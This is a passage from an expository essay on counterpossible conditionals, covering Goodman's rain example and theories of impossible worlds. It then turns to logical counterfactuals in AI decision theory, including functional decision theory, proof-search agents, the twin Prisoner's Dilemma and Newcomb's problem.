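The heuristic has trouble with the rain sentence and its companion. It implies that anyone who accepts that it would be raining should reject the claim that it would not be raining, yet people accept both. A vacuist can answer that the heuristic is only a default, which people override when the consequent obviously follows from the antecedent. This answer is plausible for this pair, but it does not explain why philosophers who know the proof of explosion well still deny that the moon would be made of cheese.

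Vacuism also brings back the original problem of counterpossibles, and Brogaard and Salerno show that this problem affects ordinary arguments. In their example, an adviser tells an overconfident student that even if he finishes graduate school, it will still be false that he would have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem if the theorem had been false. The theorem is necessarily true, so vacuism makes the counterfactual about refuting it true. The adviser's sensible remark then implies that the student will not finish graduate school.

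Williamson argues that counterpossibles that seem false no longer seem so when one thinks them through. Suppose someone answered 11 to "What is 5 + 7?" but believes he answered 13. It seems false that if 5 + 7 were 13, he would have got the sum right. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more such steps lead to 0 being 1. So if he had given no right answers, he would have given one. Brogaard and Salerno reply that these steps assume that whatever follows from what is true at the closest worlds is also true there, which non-vacuists deny.

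The reply works, but it makes Goodman's problem harder to solve. Someone who rejects the inference from "5 + 7 would be 13" to "5 + 6 would be 12" needs a reason to insist on the inference from "it would be raining and not raining" to "it would be raining".

### New meanings for "and" and "not"

In *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* (2021), Kocurek and Jerzak proposed that a counterlogical is non-trivial only when its antecedent changes the meanings of the logical words. They list Goodman among the philosophers who think that all counterlogicals are vacuously true, although other counterpossibles can be false. Ferreira also holds this view, which implies that the plainly true counterlogicals are true because all counterlogicals are true.

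Kocurek and Jerzak start from Saul Kripke's observation that people describe counterfactual situations in their own language. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus. If people had used them for two different objects, Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus, though the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would have been false.

They apply this to the conditional that if intuitionistic logic were correct, the continuum hypothesis would still be true or not true. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. The conditional sounds false because excluded middle is not a law of intuitionistic logic. But if "or" and "not" have their classical meanings, the consequent cannot be false. So people who hear the sentence as false must be giving these words their intuitionistic meanings.

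Kocurek and Jerzak do not present this theory as an answer to Goodman, but it implies that the rain sentence can be false only if "and" changes its meaning. If "and" and "not" keep their classical meanings, the sentence is vacuously true. If "not" takes on a paraconsistent meaning and "and" keeps its usual rules, the sentence is still true, while the conditional ending "the moon would be made of cheese" can be false. Kocurek and Jerzak illustrate a change to "and" with an imaginary city of Quine's where people use "and" to mean "or". There, "it is raining and not raining" is true on a dry day, so it does not follow that it is raining. An ordinary speaker has no reason to understand "and" in that way, which explains why the rain sentence seems so secure.

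The drawback is that nobody who uses "and" and "not" in their classical senses can truly deny that the moon would be made of cheese if it were raining and not raining. Kocurek and Jerzak accept this, and they find a similar sentence about the moon hard to deny once it says explicitly that the connectives are classical. But Nolan, who keeps classical logic, denies that all Australians would vote for the Greens if some distant electron both had and lacked negative charge. According to Kocurek and Jerzak, either he is wrong or he has changed the meaning of a logical word. He could reasonably object that he was using "not" in his usual sense.

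### Three layers of worlds

Huang and Wen (2026) distinguish kinds of impossibility in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*. Their system SCP divides worlds into three layers. Some are metaphysically possible. Others are metaphysically impossible but still obey classical logic, such as a world where gold has atomic number 50. The rest are "anti-logical" worlds, where classical logic may fail. A function again selects the relevant worlds for each antecedent.

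The function selects only metaphysically possible worlds when the antecedent is metaphysically possible, and only worlds that obey classical logic when it is logically possible. This is a version of Strangeness of Impossibility with two boundaries. It supports Ferreira's rule only when the antecedent A is logically possible. Under that rule, if several things would be true if A were true, whatever they jointly entail would be true too.

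Kocurek and Jerzak had stated a similar restricted principle without endorsing it. Huang and Wen add a logic that combines the rule with non-trivial counterlogicals, and they prove that it is sound, complete and decidable. The logic restores many of the harmless inferences that, on Nolan's account, depend on which worlds are closest. For example, from "If gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal", we can infer "If gold had atomic number 50, it would be a metal or a gas".

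The rule does not apply to the rain sentence, because its antecedent is logically impossible. The function can select only anti-logical worlds for that antecedent, and in those worlds the model assigns truth values directly to every sentence, including conjunctions. SCP therefore allows the function to select World 1. An extended system, SCP1, requires the function always to select at least one world, so that no counterfactual is true merely because no world was selected. The selected world still need not follow the rules for "and". For "if it were raining and not raining", SCP guarantees only the consequent "it would be raining and not raining".

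## Logical counterfactuals in decision theory from 2010 to 2026

Since about 2010, artificial intelligence researchers have developed theories of rational choice that tell agents to act on counterfactuals with impossible antecedents. They call these conditionals logical counterfactuals. More is at stake in these theories than in whether it would be raining if it were raining and not raining, on which little depends in practice.

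### An algorithm with only one output

A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so it computes some function f. Suppose f(x) = b. To decide whether b is the best choice, the program has to compare it with some alternative c. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes this as the agent asking what would happen if f(x) were c. But f(x) = b is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336, so f(x) = c is true in no possible world.

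Causal decision theory, the standard theory, avoids this by supposing a different physical act rather than a different output. The agent considers what the act would cause and holds everything else fixed. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue that the theory gives bad advice to an agent facing a copy of itself. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two identical programs each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

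Neither program's act causes the other's, so causal decision theory holds fixed the probability p that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better whatever p is, so both twins defect and get 1. Many decision theorists accept that defecting is the rational choice. Soares and Fallenstein object that the twins cannot act differently from each other, so the comparison relies on outcomes that cannot occur.

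Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, shares a central idea with Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010): an agent should evaluate the outputs of its algorithm rather than the movements of its hardware. Suppose twins who run the same algorithm play a prisoner's dilemma. If the algorithm outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and get 2, and if it outputs "defect", both defect and get 1. The agent therefore cooperates, but only after considering what would happen if its algorithm output "defect", which the algorithm cannot do.

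### Evaluating actions by searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein make this reasoning precise with a search for proofs in Peano arithmetic. Let A() be the agent's algorithm and E() a program for the whole environment, including the agent. The search works as follows:

1. List the outcomes from best to worst.
2. For each outcome o in turn, and each action a, check whether arithmetic proves A() = a → E() = o.
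3. Return the first action for which there is a proof, or a default action if there is none.

No real computer could always tell whether a proof exists, so Soares and Fallenstein offer the procedure as a definition of the best action, not a practical program. For the twins, it finds no proof that either action brings 3, since the other twin would do the same. It then finds a proof that cooperating brings 2 and returns "cooperate".

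The arrow is the material conditional, so the search can recommend a suboptimal action when arithmetic proves that the agent will not take it. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low bring payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm under evaluation always outputs Low. Arithmetic then proves A() ≠ Med and, by explosion, A() = Med → E() = 3. If the search checks Med before High, it recommends Med, which actually brings only 2.

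This is a practical version of the original problem of counterpossibles. A vacuist can say that "if the algorithm output Med, the outcome would be 3" is true but uninformative. However, a procedure that relies on such truths recommends the wrong action.

The error does not arise when an algorithm runs the search to evaluate itself. Suppose arithmetic proved that the algorithm does not return Med. Arithmetic would then also prove that if the algorithm returns Med, the agent gets the best outcome, so the algorithm would return either Med or another action proved to bring that outcome. It cannot return Med if arithmetic proves only truths. If it returns another action, the conditional proved for that action has a true antecedent, and the agent does get the best outcome. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. They still find the failure with other algorithms troubling,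 and in the extended version, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), they wonder whether something that always outputs Low counts as an agent.

But evaluating oneself is not always safe. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

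Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing." If P is provable, a long enough search finds the proof and the agent takes the $5. P is then true, because the agent gets $5 and the second conditional has a false antecedent. The agent's theory can prove all of this, so it proves that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, any theory that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence. P is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

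In Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, a proof that the agent will not take an action makes that action look best, which undermines the proof. In the $10 case, by contrast, a misleading proof makes the $10 look worthless, so the agent leaves it, which makes the proof correct.

Because hardware can fail, an agent could be left slightly unsure what it will do, so that supposing it acts differently is not supposing something impossible. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of an agent that would take the right-hand path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent expects that if it went right, it would be insane and the result would be disastrous, and it may go left for that reason alone. Strangeness of Impossibility would worsen this problem, because it ranks worlds with damaged circuits closer than any world where the undamaged program gives a different output. Demski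 and Garrabrant conclude that decision theory needs counterlogicals, and that this rules out most existing accounts of counterfactuals.

### What functional decision theory leaves undefined

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, develop the idea into functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose the output of its decision function that would have the best results. Like its rivals, FDT assigns an action a the expected utility

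EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the value of o. The theories disagree about P(a ↪ o), the probability of o on the supposition of a. FDT takes it to be the probability of o if the agent's decision function had output a.

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that adjusts an agent's probabilities to represent any given logical sentence being true, but they admit that it is unclear how to define one. Instead, they give the agent a graph whose arrows represent which facts, including mathematical ones, depend on which others. To evaluate an output, the agent sets the corresponding node to that value and updates everything downstream. Causal decision theory can use the same method, but researchers can infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for logical dependence, and call this perhaps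 the largest open problem for FDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, add that a full specification of FDT also needs an account of similarity between algorithms.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a different decision function. They test this on Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, because the predictor modelled the agent's actual function, the agent must imagine her predicting as if that function behaved differently, and so must again make the impossible supposition.

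They think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is presumably a contradiction. FDT agents also need to answer only a narrow range of questions, mainly about how predictions would vary with their output. The second point has some force. The first is weaker, because an agent that has worked out its own output can't treat the alternatives as open in the way that someone who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can.

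### Which world is closest for the twins

The twins show how much depends on the missing account. Suppose both in fact defect, and consider what the agent would get if their shared algorithm output "cooperate". No possible world makes this true, so the extended semantics has to choose among impossible worlds such as these:

| World | Output of the algorithm | Agent | Twin | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
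| Actual world | Defect | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| Neither act changes | Cooperate | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| Only the agent's act changes | Cooperate | Cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| Both acts change | Cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |

Defecting brings 1, because that is what actually happens. If both acts change at the closest world, the agent should cooperate. If only its own act changes, it should defect. If neither changes, the two outputs are equally good.

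On the minimal-change measure, the closest world is the one where neither twin's act changes, because it adds only the false output to the actual truths. This removes FDT's reason for cooperating, which depends on its being true that if the algorithm output "cooperate", both twins would cooperate. That conditional seems obvious, much as Goodman's counterlogicals do, but the extended semantics can make both kinds of conditional false because an impossible world can contain the antecedent without its usual consequences.

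This parallel is an inference that neither Goodman nor the decision theorists discussed here draw. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Bjerring and an early paper by Brogaard and Salerno, but not Goodman. Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper doesn't cite him either, so there is no sign that he influenced this work.

Causal decision theorists can accept that both twins would cooperate if the algorithm output "cooperate", but they deny that an agent should choose on that basis. The difficulty is therefore not an argument for their theory, but it shows that adding impossible worlds to the semantics is not enough to yield FDT's advice.

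An obvious repair is to give priority to the rule that each twin does what the algorithm outputs. Only the last world in the table obeys this rule, so that world becomes the closest. But that world breaks the rule connecting the algorithm's code to its output. The repair therefore has to preserve what follows from the output while giving up what determines it. A graph does this if its arrows are already in the right places.

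The graph is easy to draw when the opponent is a perfect copy of the agent, but Soares and Fallenstein mention harder cases. Suppose the opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. If the graph connects the opponent's act to both the agent's algorithm and a source of chance, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the graph omits the connection to the algorithm, defecting is better. Opponents whose programs are in another language, or that rely on a rough model of the agent, are harder still to handle. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm gave an output it cannot give, and how that would affect other algorithms. They are not sure the question has an answer.

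### Two meanings of "the agent's algorithm"

Another way to reconcile the code with the output is to keep the mathematics fixed and suppose that the agent runs different code. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), Kocurek argued that FDT usually needs only this supposition. He favours causal decision theory but grants FDT's verdicts for the sake of argument.

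His point depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "the agent's algorithm". "If the number of planets were odd" describes a possibility, since there could have been seven planets, but "if eight were odd" does not. Similarly, "the agent's algorithm" can refer to the particular function the agent actually uses, which Kocurek calls δ. On this *de re* reading, the algorithm could not have recommended anything else. On the *de dicto* reading, the phrase refers at each world to whichever algorithm the agent uses there, so the algorithm could have recommended something else, because the agent could have used a different one.

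Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading still gives FDT's verdicts in standard cases such as Newcomb's problem. If the agent had used an algorithm that takes one box, the predictor would probably have noticed. The reading also suits most people better, since they do not know which algorithm they use and need to account for that uncertainty.

This seems right for a predictor who has studied the agent, but less so for twins. If the agent had run another program, a twin in another room would not necessarily have run it too. One can suppose that whatever algorithm they share is different, but that assumes the connection FDT was supposed to explain. Yudkowsky and Soares also want their theory to cover systems that compute the same function on opposite sides of the universe, with no relevant common cause.

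Counterpossibles return if the agent is certain that it would still use δ whatever δ recommended. Let δ̂ be the algorithm that the agent uses at each world, and P(C || A) the probability of C on the supposition that A. Kocurek calls the following assumption Counterfactual Robustness:

P(δ̂ = δ || δ̂ recommends a) = P(δ̂ = δ || δ recommends a) = 1

Suppose that the agent's algorithm, whichever it is, recommends a. Robustness implies that this algorithm is δ, so δ recommends a. Now suppose instead that δ recommends a. Robustness implies that the agent still uses δ, so the agent's algorithm recommends a. Each supposition makes the other certain. If such suppositions are interchangeable, the two readings assign the same probability to every outcome, and the *de dicto* reading no longer avoids the impossibility.

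Kocurek notes that Robustness violates Strangeness of Impossibility. The agent could have used an algorithm that recommends a, so the first supposition is true in some possible worlds. Under Strangeness of Impossibility, those worlds would be closer than any impossible world. Robustness instead requires the closest worlds to be ones where the agent still uses δ and δ recommends something it cannot recommend.

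Few people satisfy this assumption, though Kocurek allows that someone might after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. Artificial agents with access to their own source code more plausibly satisfy it, and researchers developed functional decision theory (FDT) partly for them. Kocurek's first argument is therefore least helpful for artificial agents, the case to which FDT's defenders particularly want to apply the theory.

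### Probabilities on an impossible supposition

For agents that do need counterpossibles, Kocurek answers an objection that Schwarz raised in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). FDT calculates expected utilities, so the numbers it assigns to outcomes must obey the probability axioms even on an impossible supposition. The axioms imply that "A and B" is never more probable than A. If the supposition that it is raining and not raining gives that contradiction probability 1, then "it is raining" and "it is not raining" must each have probability 1 too. But the axioms also require those two probabilities to add up to 1.

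Kocurek replies that this confuses the theorist's "and" and "not" with the agent's. The axioms use the theorist's words, which always have their classical meanings, but the agent may interpret its own words differently under the supposition. Its sentence "it is raining and not raining" can then have probability 1, while the classical conjunction of "it is raining" with its classical negation still has probability 0.

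The reply removes the inconsistency, but it also means that the axioms do not help with Goodman's problem. Suppose the agent gives all the probability to World 1, where the contradiction is true but "it is raining" is not. The contradiction then has probability 1 and "it is raining" has probability 0. If the agent gives all the probability to World 2 instead, both sentences have probability 1. Each assignment satisfies the axioms as Kocurek understands them. Applying the axioms to the agent's own words would rule out the first assignment, but it would also rule out the second.

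Another question is how an agent could know what depends on what. Kocurek doubts that one similarity ordering or graph works in every case, and suggests that artificial agents might learn which ones bring the most utility in typical situations. Demski and Garrabrant identify a difficulty for this kind of learning. An agent that tries actions at random learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In their example, an employer who can read the source code of applicants for a job as a guard will not foresee a random theft, but will refuse to hire an applicant whose normal policy is to steal.

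Kocurek wants a more principled account, and adapts the theory he developed with Jerzak. On this theory, an agent evaluates a counterpossible by considering other interpretations of its words, and worlds where the antecedent is true on those interpretations, and then checking whether the consequent is true there too. People know how to reason about other interpretations, which may explain how they can know counterpossibles.

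He admits this is incomplete, because only some interpretations are reasonable and context has to determine which. In the twins case, reinterpreting the name of the algorithm can make "the algorithm outputs 'cooperate'" true without settling what either twin does. The interpretation therefore has to be combined with a world where both cooperate, and choosing that world raises the same question as before.

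### Other proposals

*Motivating a Semantics of Logical Counterfactuals* (2017), a LessWrong post, considers whether FDT could simply adopt a logic without explosion. It argues that choosing a logic because it permits the intuitively correct inferences would be ad hoc. It also argues that an ideal decision theory needs an account of what logical counterfactuals mean, and that the theories of impossible worlds FDT's defenders cite do not provide a suitable one. The same complaint applies to rankings of impossible worlds chosen to fit the desired verdicts.

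Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes avoiding the impossible supposition. On his account, if an agent knows so much about itself that only one option is consistent, it should set some of that knowledge aside and compare the consistent situations that remain. In the choice between $5 and $10, the agent forgets that it maximizes money and compares agents that take $5 with agents that take $10. In FDT's terms, this replaces the function f, in every process that depends on it, with a similar function f′ that gives the other output.

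Leong leaves open how similar f′ must be. The method also requires knowing which processes depend on f, which he argues can vary with what the agent knows. An agent who knows only that the other player will choose A should treat that choice as fixed. An agent who knows only that the other player will make the same choice it does should expect the two choices to vary together. If the twins know both that they will defect and that they will act alike, the method needs a rule for which fact to forget. Forgetting that they will defect favours cooperation, while forgetting that they will act alike favours defection.

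Causal decision theory may need impossible worlds too. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) examines bets on deterministic laws of nature. On the usual semantics, if determinism is true, the laws would have been different had the agent acted otherwise. Causal decision theory therefore advises the agent to deny Newtonian physics, however confident they are that it is true. The paper offers two remedies, one that adds impossible worlds to the semantics and one that uses rigid designators, which refer to the same thing at every world. Like Kocurek's approach, the second remedy changes the description of the problem rather than the worlds.

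Some recent work on learning agents drops classical game theory's assumption that the other players' policies stay the same when one player considers changing its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) specifies how the agents' policies may depend on one another and defines an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is best given those dependencies. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The definition relies on a method of evaluating counterfactuals that the agents already share, so it does not explain why that method is correct.

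Huang and Wen do not discuss decision theory, but their 2026 logic lets one suppose a false output without explosion. The logic has no rules for calculating an algorithm's output, so "the algorithm outputs 'cooperate'" can be true at a world that obeys classical logic. If each twin does what the algorithm outputs at the selected worlds, ordinary reasoning shows that both cooperate and the agent's payoff is 2. But Huang and Wen show that a metaphysically necessary truth can fail at the worlds selected for an impossible antecedent, so the logic does not guarantee that the twins still follow their algorithm there. Someone applying it to FDT would have to assume that they do.
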